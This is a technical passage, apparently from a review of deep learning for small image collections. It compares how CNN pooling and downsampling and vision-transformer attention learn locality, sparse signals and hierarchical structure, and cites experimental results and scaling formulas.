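The original cluster fills one block and the shifted cluster straddles two, so the 4 by 4 grids differ. The 2 by 2 grids are identical. They still show that the top left quarter contains four active pixels, but no longer where in that quarter. (Average pooling would give the same numbers divided by four at each step, and max pooling would give a 1 wherever the count is above zero.)

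Some small moves still change the output. If the original cluster moves one pixel to the right instead, half of it lands in the top right quarter, and the last grid contains two 2s. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, calculated how often this happens for single active pixels on an empty line. After $k$ layers with filters of width $F$ that move in steps of $F$, each unit counts the active pixels in a stretch of $F^k$ positions. A one-pixel move changes a count only if the pixel crosses the border between two stretches, which happens with probability about $1/F^k$. With $F = 2$, that is 1/2 after one layer and 1/32 after five, the number of pooling steps in VGG. Without downsampling, filters with equal weights also blur positions, but sensitivity to a one-pixel move falls only in proportion to $1/k$.

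Downsampling combines nearby clusters before distant ones. Suppose the 8 by 8 image has a second cluster in the bottom right corner. The two clusters occupy different units in both smaller grids, and only a third step, which reduces the image to a single value, combines them. Real CNNs use overlapping filters, so they combine neighbouring regions somewhat earlier, but they still combine nearby regions before distant ones.

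Summing over a larger area also collects more noise. CNNs set negative values to zero, so positive and negative noise can't cancel in later layers, and Tomasini and colleagues find that sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to $F^k$. This is a drawback for sparse signals, because a larger area adds noise from more empty positions but no more signal. Filters that remove most of the noise before pooling reduce the problem.

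### Learned tolerance and test error

A CNN doesn't need dedicated pooling layers to become tolerant of small deformations of the image. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) compared versions of VGG that differed only in how they downsampled. Some used max or average pooling, some used convolutions with a step of two, and one kept the top left value of each 2 by 2 block. Before training, the networks with pooling were less sensitive to small deformations. After training, all versions were about equally sensitive, because the networks had learned smoother filters, which act like averages. On ImageNet, training made the network with pooling more sensitive.

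Every version still halved the resolution at the same places, so the experiment shows that the method of downsampling matters little, but it didn't test whether a CNN can do without downsampling. The networks also had at least 50,000 training images from which to learn smooth filters, and built-in pooling may matter more with only 200 scans.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured how closely this tolerance goes with accuracy. They deformed images smoothly, as if the pictures were printed on a slightly stretched rubber sheet, and compared the effect on the network's output $f$ with that of random noise of the same size:

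$$R_f = \frac{\langle \lVert f(\tau x) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x + \eta) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

Here $\tau x$ is the deformed image, $\eta$ is the noise, and the brackets denote a typical value over many images. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between $R_f$ and test error was 0.97, and test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$. An $R_f$ of 0.04 therefore corresponds to an error of about 4%.

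The ratio $R_f$ was close to 1 in untrained networks, so a CNN's architecture doesn't provide this relative tolerance by itself. During training, the ratio rose in an FCN but fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern CNNs, provided they had about 1,000 or more training images. The correlation doesn't prove that tolerance causes accuracy, since better training could improve both. For example, pretraining an EfficientNet (a modern CNN) on ImageNet lowered both $R_f$ and the error.

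### The Sparse Random Hierarchy Model

To explain the correlation, *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) uses artificial data in which small displacements never change the label. Its Sparse Random Hierarchy Model generates each input from a label in $L$ levels. A rule first replaces the label with $s$ features, and at each further level a rule replaces each feature with $s$ smaller ones. For example, "dog" might become a head and a body, and the head might then become ears and eyes. Each label or feature has $m$ equally likely rules, and the sequences that these rules produce are synonyms. No sequence belongs to two different features, so the input determines the label.

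In the model, each feature occupies one randomly chosen position in a compartment of $s_0 + 1$ positions. The other $s_0$ positions are empty, which makes the data sparse. At the next level, each empty position produces a block of empty positions, so the informative positions are also clustered.

For example, let $s = 2$, $s_0 = 1$ and $L = 2$. The label becomes two features, A and B, in four positions, such as "A, empty, empty, B" or "empty, A, empty, B". Each position then expands into four, giving an input of 16 positions, four of them informative. Because a feature can move within its compartment without changing the label, the same four features can appear in 64 layouts. Similarly, a drawing of a dog still shows a dog if its ears are slightly further apart.

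Tomasini and Wyart measured how many training examples a network needs to reach a test error of 10%. With $n_c$ classes, the results follow

$$P_{\text{LCN}} \sim C_0\,(s_0+1)^L\, n_c\, m^L \qquad\qquad P_{\text{CNN}} \sim C_1\,(s_0+1)^2\, n_c\, m^L$$

where $C_1$ is a constant and $C_0$ grows roughly as $s^{L/2}$. For data without empty positions, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep CNN can learn the task from a number of examples that grows roughly as $m^L$.

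With $s_0 = 3$ and $L = 4$, the empty positions multiply the number of examples by $4^4 = 256$ for the LCN and by $4^2 = 16$ for the CNN. The table shows how these factors depend on the number of levels.

| Levels | LCN, factor for $s_0 = 3$ | CNN, factor for $s_0 = 3$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | Measured law |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | Measured law |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | Extrapolation |

The experiments cover two and three levels. The factors are equal at two levels, so the evidence that they grow differently comes from the three-level data.

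The LCN's factor arises because each weight in its first layer is applied to one fixed position. With $s_0 = 3$ and $L = 4$, that position contains a feature in only one of 256 examples. The other 255 contribute nothing to the weight's first update, so the network needs 256 times as many examples. A CNN's weight is applied to many positions in every input, so those positions include a feature more often. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation yet for the CNN's quadratic factor.

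These factors compare inputs with the same number of levels, so the sparser inputs are also larger. For inputs of equal size, sparsity usually makes the task easier for the LCN, because fewer informative positions leave fewer levels to learn. For example, an input of 256 positions with $s = m = 2$ has eight levels if it has no empty positions, and the LCN's formula gives 4,096 examples per class, ignoring constants. With one empty position per feature, the input has four levels and the formula gives 1,024.

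The networks became insensitive to displacements and to synonym swaps at about the same training set size at which they learned the task. Displaced and synonymous versions of a feature all have the same correlation with the label, so a network with enough examples to detect this correlation can group them together. This would explain why tolerance and accuracy are correlated on CIFAR-10. Tomasini and Wyart could not test the explanation on photographs because they had no way to swap synonyms in them.

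The LCN and CNN behind the two laws were built to match the data. They had one layer per level, and their filters were as wide as a patch, $s(s_0+1)$, and moved in steps of that size. Nobody knows the number of levels or the patch width for a real collection of scans. Tomasini and Wyart found that VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and FCNs also became insensitive to displacements and synonyms together, but they did not test any transformers.

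Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with CNNs at predicting the last symbol of a sequence with no empty positions from the other symbols. Their theory predicts that, up to a shared factor, a transformer needs about $m^{2\ell+1}$ examples to work out the hidden features up to $\ell$ levels above the symbols, and a CNN needs about $m^{\ell+2}$. With $m = 4$ and $\ell = 3$, these expressions equal 16,384 and 1,024.

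The measured learning curves agreed with the predicted rates. An LCN improved as fast as the CNN at first, but later only at the transformer's rate, so Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the CNN's advantage mainly to weight sharing. Their CNN also matched the data's hierarchy, and their transformer had only attention layers, so the comparison probably overstates the CNN's advantage. It also doesn't show how well a transformer learns to ignore displacements.

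### Pooling geometry

The choice of which positions to pool together affects which relations a network can represent efficiently. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, measure this with the separation rank. Divide the pixels of an image into two groups, $I$ and $J$. The separation rank of a function $h$ is the smallest $R$ for which

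$$h(x) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{R} g_\nu(x_I)\; g'_\nu(x_J)$$

With $R = 1$, the function is a product of one factor that depends only on $I$ and another that depends only on $J$, so it can't represent whether the two groups match. A higher rank allows more interaction between the groups.

A network with 2 by 2 pooling divides a 32 by 32 image into 256 blocks in the first pooling step. If $I$ and $J$ are the black and white squares of a chessboard pattern, every block contains pixels from both groups, and the rank can reach at least $2^{256}$ even if the network starts with only two feature maps. If $I$ is the top half of the image and $J$ the bottom half, no block contains pixels from both until the last pooling step. The rank then can't exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer, which was at most 128 in Cohen and Shashua's experiments.

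One experiment trained networks on 20,000 images of blobs with holes. Networks with ordinary 2 by 2 pooling were better at judging how solid a blob was, which depends on neighbouring pixels, while networks that pooled each position with its mirror images were better at judging whether the blob was symmetric. By the same logic, ordinary pooling suits a label that depends on a tight group of calcium specks, but not one that depends on whether the left and right lungs match.

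The theorem applies to networks that pool by multiplying values. For CNNs with max or average pooling, Cohen and Shashua have only experiments, which gave the same ranking. The theorem is also about how large a network has to be, not how many examples it needs.

### Where downsampling fails

Downsampling can erase an object smaller than the distance between neighbouring units, which is 32 pixels after VGG's five pooling steps. Without any filters in between, five rounds of average pooling would dilute a single bright pixel to 1/1,024 of its value. Max pooling would preserve the value, but it would also keep the strongest noise in the area and merge two specks in the same area into one. A network that keeps only the top left value of each 2 by 2 block would have a 3/4 chance of losing the pixel at the first step.

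*No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (Sunkara and Luo, 2022) describes a way to shrink the grid without discarding values. It moves the four values of each 2 by 2 block into four separate channels, then combines the channels using a convolution with a step of one. Sunkara and Luo tested this in YOLOv5, a CNN that detects objects, on photographs from the COCO collection. Average precision for small objects, a score from 0 to 100, rose from 14.1 to 16.0 in the smallest version of YOLOv5 but only from 31.8 to 32.4 in the largest. The largest version's score across all object sizes fell from 49.0 to 48.5. The modified networks had 13 to 21% more weights, which may account for part of the gains.

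Another problem is aliasing, where the output depends on how a pattern lines up with the sampling grid. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one position, every pair contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

To fix this, Zhang computes the maximum at every position and blurs the result slightly before dropping every second value. The two outputs become [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are much closer together. On ImageNet, blurring raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

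Blurring works less well on unfamiliar images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class up to 20% of the time for images unlike those in training. This problem is likely to be worse with small training sets, because they cover fewer kinds of image. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves exact shift invariance without blurring by choosing which positions to keep based on their values, so that the sampling grid moves with the image.

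Tolerance to displacement is a disadvantage when the label depends on absolute position. Weight sharing makes absolute position hard to use even before any downsampling. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (2018) shows that ordinary CNNs do badly at converting between a pair of coordinates and a pixel in an image. With two added input channels containing each pixel's row and column, the networks solved the task, trained 150 times faster and needed 10 to 100 times fewer weights.

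These channels are risky on a small dataset. *GeoPos* (2024) points out that a network with coordinate channels can learn where features happen to appear in the training images. If all twelve known gold deposits lie in the north of a region, such a network may learn to predict gold there.

### How a U-Net restores detail

To outline a lesion, a network must label every pixel, which requires both wide context and exact positions. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed the *U-Net* (2015) for this task in biomedicine, where thousands of training images are rarely available. Its encoder first downsamples the image like an ordinary CNN, then its decoder enlarges the grid until it has one output per pixel.

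The decoder can't recover exact positions from the smallest grid alone. In the 8 by 8 example, the 2 by 2 grid shows only that four of the 16 pixels in the top left quarter are active. The U-Net therefore adds skip connections, which copy the encoder's feature maps to the decoder at the same resolution. When the decoder has enlarged its grid to 4 by 4, it receives the encoder's 4 by 4 map as extra channels, which narrows the cluster's location to one or two blocks. At 8 by 8 it receives the full-resolution map, which contains the exact pixels. Convolutions then combine the copied maps with the decoder's own, so the output can use both the deep layers' evidence that the cluster is a lesion and the early layers' outline of it.

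*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, compares a U-Net with a similar network without skip connections on images of small, tightly packed shapes. The U-Net achieved a mean intersection over union of 0.943, compared with 0.870 for the other network. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. Skip connections help less on tasks that need less fine detail, and some popular networks for labelling pixels, such as DeepLabV3, have no such connections.

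## What global attention has to learn from the data

From the first training step, a CNN combines neighbouring values, and its downsampling merges neighbouring regions before distant ones. A ViT has neither built in, so it has to learn from the training images which patches lie near one another, which of them matter for the label, and how small parts make up larger ones.

### Learning which patches belong together

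A 14 by 14 grid contains 19,110 pairs of patches, of which 364 share a side. A ViT's positional embeddings are random before training, so nothing in the model distinguishes those 364 pairs from the rest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training on many images, patches that are close together tend to have similar positional embeddings.

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved that gradient descent can produce such a grouping in a simplified ViT. Their artificial images have $D$ patches, divided into groups of $C$, such as 2 by 2 blocks, and the grouping is the same in every image. In each image, one group chosen at random carries the signal. Each patch in that group contains a feature $w^*$ multiplied by the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Patches in other groups sometimes contain $w^*$ with a random sign, and all patches contain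 noise.

The stray features outnumber those in the signal group, so adding up all the features doesn't reliably reveal the label. Any model that computes a weighted sum of the patches and then applies a fixed function misclassifies at least one image in eight. A model can do better by finding a group whose patches all agree, but it needs information about which patches belong to each group.

The simplified ViT has one layer and one head, and computes

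$$F(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \sigma\!\left( D \sum_{j=1}^{D} S_{ij}\, \langle v, X_j \rangle \right)$$

Here $v$ is a learned feature, $\langle v, X_j \rangle$ measures how strongly patch $j$ contains it, and $\sigma$ is a polynomial that amplifies large values. $S_{ij}$ is the attention weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$. In this model the weight depends only on the positions of the two patches, whereas in an ordinary ViT it also depends on their contents.

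Training goes through three phases. In the first, $v$ aligns with $w^*$ while attention stays almost even across the image, so the network is still no better than a weighted sum. In the second, the remaining errors raise the attention scores between patches of the same group faster than the scores between groups. In the third, once attention is concentrated within groups, $v$ grows again and the error falls towards zero. At the end of training, each patch's $C$ largest scores are with patches in its own group.

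The theorem requires a number of training images polynomial in $d$, the length of a patch vector, but it doesn't specify the exponent, so it gives no usable count. Two further theorems compare learning with and without prior information about the groups. If a network keeps its learned attention weights and trains on a second dataset with the same groups but a different feature, the number of images it needs grows only as a power of $\log D$. For an algorithm that starts without information about the groups, the number grows as a power of $D$. A CNN whose filters happened to match the groups would have this information built in from the start.

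On ImageNet, a small ViT whose attention ignored the contents of patches reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version, so this simplification is less drastic than it seems. The assumption about the data matters more. When Jelassi and colleagues replaced the structured patches with independent Gaussian noise and used a small CNN to determine the labels, a one-layer ViT reached a low test error, but its embeddings did not reflect the CNN's groups. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a ViT has learned which patches are neighbours.

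Having to learn which parts of an image are neighbours is an advantage when their positions in the grid are misleading. Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 images into small blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every image. With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, two CNNs (ResNet-18 and VGG-19) lost much of their accuracy, while a ViT with patches of the same size did as well as before. When they undid the rearrangement, they found that the ViT's embeddings had recovered the original neighbourhoods.

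### How far attention reaches

Mean attention distance measures how local a head has become. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, leaving out the class token and rescaling so that each patch's weights add up to one. If patch $i$ is at position $p_i$ and there are $N$ patches, then

$$\text{mean attention distance} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$$

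averaged over many images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the measure as a counterpart to the size of a CNN's receptive field. With 16-pixel patches on a 14 by 14 grid, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a mean distance of just under 120 pixels. A head that attends only to directly adjacent patches has a mean distance of 16.

Large ViTs appear to need a very large number of images to learn to attend locally. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured attention distances in ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended over short distances and others over long ones, while in the highest layers all heads attended globally. When the same models were trained only on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, their lowest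 layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate.

Whether a vision transformer learns local attention depends on more than the number of images. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, point out that the smaller ViT-B/32 became somewhat local when trained on ImageNet alone, which suggests that the amount of data needed depends on the size of the model. Their own experiments show that changing the training method can also make early layers local.

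Local heads seem to perform some of the functions of early convolutions. Raghu and colleagues found that the first layer of a ViT was most similar to the lower layers of a ResNet when they compared only its most local heads, and the similarity fell steadily as they included more global heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found fewer strongly local heads when a ResNet processed the image before the transformer did. These findings don't prove that the missing local heads caused the lower accuracy on ImageNet, since too little data could have caused both. A long attention distance also doesn't prove that the predictions depend on distant patches, but experimenters can test this by removing that attention from a trained model.

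### A few informative patches among many

Suppose a lesion lies in four of the 196 patches of a scan, as a lesion ten pixels across would if it straddled a corner of the patch grid. The class token has to collect information from those four patches. If a head scores each of the $k$ informative patches higher than each of the other $n-k$ by a gap $\delta$, the softmax gives the informative patches a combined share of

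$$\frac{k\,e^{\delta}}{k\,e^{\delta} + n - k}$$

With $n = 196$ patches, of which $k = 4$ are relevant, equal scores give the relevant patches 2% of the attention. They get 13% if their scores are higher by 2, half at a gap of about 3.9, and 90% at about 6.1. This effect is called attention dilution, because the small shares of the 192 irrelevant patches can add up to more than the larger shares of the four relevant ones.

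Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, solve the same expression for the gap. To give the informative tokens a share of at least $c$, a head needs

$$\delta \ge \ln\!\left( \frac{n-k}{k} \cdot \frac{c}{1-c} \right)$$

The gap therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the scan covers four times the area and the lesion still fills four patches, giving those patches 90% of the attention requires a gap of about 7.5 instead of 6.1. If smaller patches quadruple both the total number of patches and the number of informative ones, the required gap doesn't change.

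These figures illustrate the difficulty but don't prove a general result about ViTs. Real scores vary from patch to patch, and a share of 13% may be enough if the background patches contribute values near zero. A CNN that averages its last 7 by 7 grid gives each position only 2% of the total, but it can first set most background responses to zero.

A ViT has to learn the score gap, and a small training set makes this hard for two reasons. First, the signal starts out weak, because a small increase in a patch's score changes the head's output in proportion to the attention the patch already receives, which is about 1/196 at the start. Second, with only 200 scans, some background features will correlate with the diagnosis by chance, and training can raise their scores as well.

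Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, analysed this process in a model with one attention layer. Their positive examples contain a weak signal in $R$ of $L$ tokens, in different positions each time, and their negative examples contain only noise. The query starts at zero, so at first the layer simply averages all tokens. After one step of gradient descent, the output weights point partly towards the signal. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect alignment, is

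$$\frac{\pi\theta R/L}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\alpha L} + \left(\dfrac{\pi\theta R}{L}\right)^{2}}}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the signal, $\pi$ is the proportion of positive examples, and $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by the length of a token.

For 200 scans, half of them positive, with tokens of length 768, a signal of strength 5 and four informative tokens out of 196, the formula gives an alignment of 0.34. If the input contained only the four informative tokens, the same 200 scans would give 0.93. With all 196 tokens, it takes about 7,700 scans to reach 0.91. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long tokens and many examples, but it shows how much of the difficulty comes from averaging over irrelevant patches.

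The second step of gradient descent moves the query. As the number of examples grows, the query lines up with the signal, and attention concentrates on the right tokens. (For some settings of the learning rates, it can line up in the opposite direction and suppress them.)

Once trained, attention is well suited to sparse signals. Barnfield and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of informative tokens among $L$ tokens, a linear classifier needs a signal strength of order $\sqrt{L}$, whereas attention with the best possible weights needs only slightly more than $\sqrt{2 \log L}$. For 196 tokens, these expressions equal 14 and about 3.2. The result does not establish an advantage over a CNN that applies a threshold before pooling, because such a CNN is not linear.

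The number of training examples a ViT needs also depends on how sparse the signal is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, studied a ViT with one attention layer, where the label depends on which of two patterns appears in more patches. The number of examples sufficient for their proof grows with the inverse square of the fraction of patches relevant to the label, so halving the fraction quadruples that number. Removing irrelevant patches before training lowers it. A ViT may need fewer examples in practice, and the proof assumes starting weights that already separate the patterns fairly well.

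Multiple heads and layers reduce dilution in a full ViT. One head can concentrate on the lesion while eleven others spread their attention widely, and the layer keeps their outputs separate before combining them with learned weights. Skip connections add each token's previous vector to the output of attention, so a lesion patch keeps its own information even if no other token attends to it, and later layers can still pick it out. An early layer can also combine information from the four lesion patches, which may make them easier to distinguish from the background and so widen the gap in the next layer. But all these heads and layers must learn their weights from the same 200 scans.

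Dilution is a current problem in language models, whose inputs can reach a million tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens, $n$, grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines a remedy that multiplies the scores by a constant times $\log n$, so that the gap between scores widens as the input gets longer.

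Vasylenko and colleagues instead replace the softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In one version, four informative tokens get all the attention if they score 0.25 above the rest, however many others there are. Another version adjusts its sharpness to the length of the input, and a model using it that was trained on sequences of 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with sequences of 65,000 tokens. These tests used text and artificial sequences, so they don't show whether the change would help a ViT learn from a few hundred scans.

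### How small parts make up larger ones

The comparison of transformers and CNNs by Cagnetta and colleagues shows how the amount of training data needed grows when a task has several levels. Their sequences follow the rules of the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model without its empty positions. Each rule replaces one symbol with two, so four rounds give a sequence of 16 symbols. Each level has $v$ possible symbols, and $m$ is again the number of rules per symbol. The network must predict the last symbol from the first 15.

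The upper-level hidden symbols would make this much easier, because each can stand for a long stretch of the sequence. A network can infer them from correlations, because the $m$ pairs that a hidden symbol can produce all have the same correlation with the last symbol.

The correlations weaken with distance in the tree. Each link on the path between two symbols divides the average squared correlation by $m$, while the squared sampling noise falls in proportion to the number of examples. Consider a pair whose branch joins that of the last symbol $\ell + 1$ levels up. The path from the last symbol to the hidden symbol directly above the pair goes up $\ell + 1$ links and down $\ell$, or $2\ell + 1$ in all. The correlation stands out from the noise once the number of examples exceeds

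$$P_\ell^{\text{transformer}} = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}$$

where $f = m/v$ is the fraction of all possible pairs that the rules can produce.

A CNN can take a shorter route. It applies the same filter to every pair, so once it has learned to recognise hidden symbols from the pairs closest to the last symbol, it can recognise them throughout the sequence. At the next level, it can correlate the last symbol directly with pairs of hidden symbols. The path then goes up $\ell + 1$ links and down only one, which gives

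$$P_\ell^{\text{CNN}} = \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}$$

The transformer therefore needs $m^{\ell-1}$ times as many examples. For $v = 16$ and $m = 4$, values that Cagnetta and colleagues used in one of their experiments, the formulas give these approximate numbers:

| $\ell$ | Stretch of sequence covered | Transformer | CNN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 symbols | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 symbols | 22,000 | 5,500 | 4 |
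| 3 | 16 symbols | 350,000 | 22,000 | 16 |

The CNN has no advantage at the lowest level. Its advantage appears only when the network has to build on what it has already learned, and grows with each further level.

The difference also changes how fast the error falls. Each additional level of hidden symbols multiplies the excess loss, the part of the prediction error that more data could remove, by about $f$. Combining this with the example counts gives

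$$\text{transformer: } P^{-\frac{\log(1/f)}{2\log m}} \qquad\qquad \text{CNN: } P^{-\frac{\log(1/f)}{\log m}}$$

With $v = 16$ and $m = 4$, the exponent is $-1/2$ for the transformer and $-1$ for the CNN. The transformer therefore needs 100 times as many examples to reduce its excess loss to a tenth, while the CNN needs 10 times as many.

In the experiments that confirmed these rates, the loss of both networks fell in stages, as each began to use two, four, eight and finally all 16 symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam and the CNN with plain gradient descent, so they also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. It learned more slowly than the Adam-trained one by a constant factor, but its loss fell at the same rate.

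The LCN's results led Cagnetta and colleagues to credit weight sharing. The LCN kept up with the CNN for the first two drops in loss but fell behind from the third.

Weight sharing could still be the explanation, even though a transformer also applies the same projections to every token. The transformer probably uses positional embeddings to determine which tokens form a pair, and it learns a separate embedding for each position. Learning to pair the tokens at the end of a sequence therefore doesn't automatically teach it to pair those at the beginning.

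The size of the advantage may not carry over to photographs or scans. The comparison used a CNN tailored to the data and an attention-only transformer. The sequences are one-dimensional and all have the same tree. Every training step used new sequences, so the models could not memorise them. The formulas come from comparing the strength of correlations with sampling noise, not from a proof about gradient descent. The experiments support the predicted rates well, but only for data that suit this CNN perfectly.

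### Transformers on individual pixels

A ViT can still learn which pixels are neighbours if the dataset is moderately large. After comparing single pixels with 2 by 2 patches on CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on other datasets with the same small ViT. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Collection | Images | Patches of 2 × 2 | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, at reduced resolution | 1.28 million for training | 72.9 | 74.1 |
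| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 in total | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Oxford-102-Flower | about 8,000 in total | 45.8 | 46.3 |

Using single pixels instead of patches also reduced the error in estimating depth from photographs of rooms, from 0.80 to 0.72. Even on the flowers, removing the remaining locality did no harm, although both versions identified fewer than half of them correctly. These comparisons don't include a CNN, so they don't show how much locality would have helped on the same images. Training methods also matter. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier CIFAR-100 result of 72.6% for a larger ViT with 2 by 2 patches, 11 points below their own smaller model.

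Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, found a similar trend with a larger model. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the accuracy of DeiT-Base, a ViT with a data-efficient training method, rose as the patches became smaller:

| Patch width in pixels | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 68.2% |
| 8 | 64 | 76.9% |
| 4 | 256 | 80.1% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 80.8% |
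| 1 | 4,096 | 81.3% |

Most of the improvement came before the patches shrank to 4 pixels. Sixteen tokens are very few for a photograph, so the improvement probably has more to do with the extra detail and computation than with the removal of locality. Attention over single pixels also takes a lot of computation, with each head computing about 16.8 million weights for 4,096 tokens, compared with 256 for 16 tokens. For 224 by 224 pixel images, which have 50,176 tokens, Wang and colleagues switched to a model without attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Its accuracy rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 84.6% with single pixels.

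Grouping unrelated pixels into a token does much more harm than not grouping pixels at all. Nguyen and colleagues swapped the same pairs of pixels in every ImageNet photograph, then divided each image into tokens of 256 pixels. With 25,000 swaps, which moved almost every pixel, a ViT's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the positional embeddings without swapping any pixels lowered it only to 81.2%. The swaps would not affect a transformer that treats each pixel as a token, because it learns a new embedding for every position. If neighbouring cells of a grid hold unrelated measurements, one token per cell is therefore safer than patches, provided there are enough examples to learn which cells belong together.

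## Training from scratch on small image collections

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran the first large comparison between ViTs and ResNets, which are CNNs whose skip connections make very deep networks trainable. After training on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the ViTs were less accurate than ResNets of similar size. When trained on random subsets of JFT-300M, a ViT was much less accurate than a ResNet that used similar compute at 9 million images, but more accurate at 90 million.

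### Ten smaller datasets

Within a year, several groups had built transformers that matched or beat ResNets after training on ImageNet alone. In *Efficient Training of Visual Transformers with Small Datasets*, Liu, Sangineto and colleagues (2021) trained three of these transformers from scratch on smaller datasets to test whether they would still do as well. Swin uses windowed attention and merges neighbouring patches between stages. T2T builds its tokens from overlapping patches. CvT uses convolutions in every layer to compute its queries, keys and values. All three are about as large as ResNet-50, and their ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.3 points.

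Each network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last six datasets belong to DomainNet, a benchmark of pictures of the same 345 classes in six styles.

| Dataset | Training images | ResNet-50 | CvT | T2T | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,040 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 31.7 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
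| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73,257 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 71.6 |
| ClipArt | 33,525 | 63.7 | 60.3 | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| Infograph | 36,023 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Sketch | 48,212 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| Painting | 50,416 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| Quickdraw | 120,750 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 24.1 |
| Real (photographs) | 120,906 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 73.9 | 73.5 |

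Swin and T2T were less accurate than ResNet-50 on all ten datasets, by an average of 24 and 12 points respectively. CvT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on four of the datasets, including the smallest, but averaged half a point lower across all ten. Transformers with similar accuracy on ImageNet can therefore differ greatly in accuracy on small datasets.

The number of images doesn't predict the gap well. Swin was 12 points behind ResNet-50 on 2,040 flower photographs and 47 points behind on 120,750 Quickdraw pictures, but less than 2 points behind on a similar number of ordinary photographs. Quickdraw and Sketch are mostly line drawings on blank backgrounds, and this sparsity might explain why Swin did so badly on both. However, T2T came within 2 points of ResNet-50 on Quickdraw.

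Liu and colleagues also trained a plain ViT with 86 million weights, more than three times as many as ResNet-50. It reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10, 59.7% on CIFAR-100 and 11.8% on Infograph, well below ResNet-50 on all three. Training for 300 epochs instead of 100 improved every network's Infograph result by 6 to 10 points, but Swin was still 12 points behind ResNet-50 and T2T was 17 points behind.

### Building locality into the architecture

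A designer can add locality at several places in a transformer. ConViT, which d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds it to the attention weights. In most of its layers, each head combines ordinary attention with attention based only on position:

$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\;\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j) \;+\; g\;\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(-\alpha\,\lVert p_j - p_i - \Delta \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query of patch $i$ and the key of patch $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions. The second term gives the most weight to the patch at offset $\Delta$ from patch $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it does so. The gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

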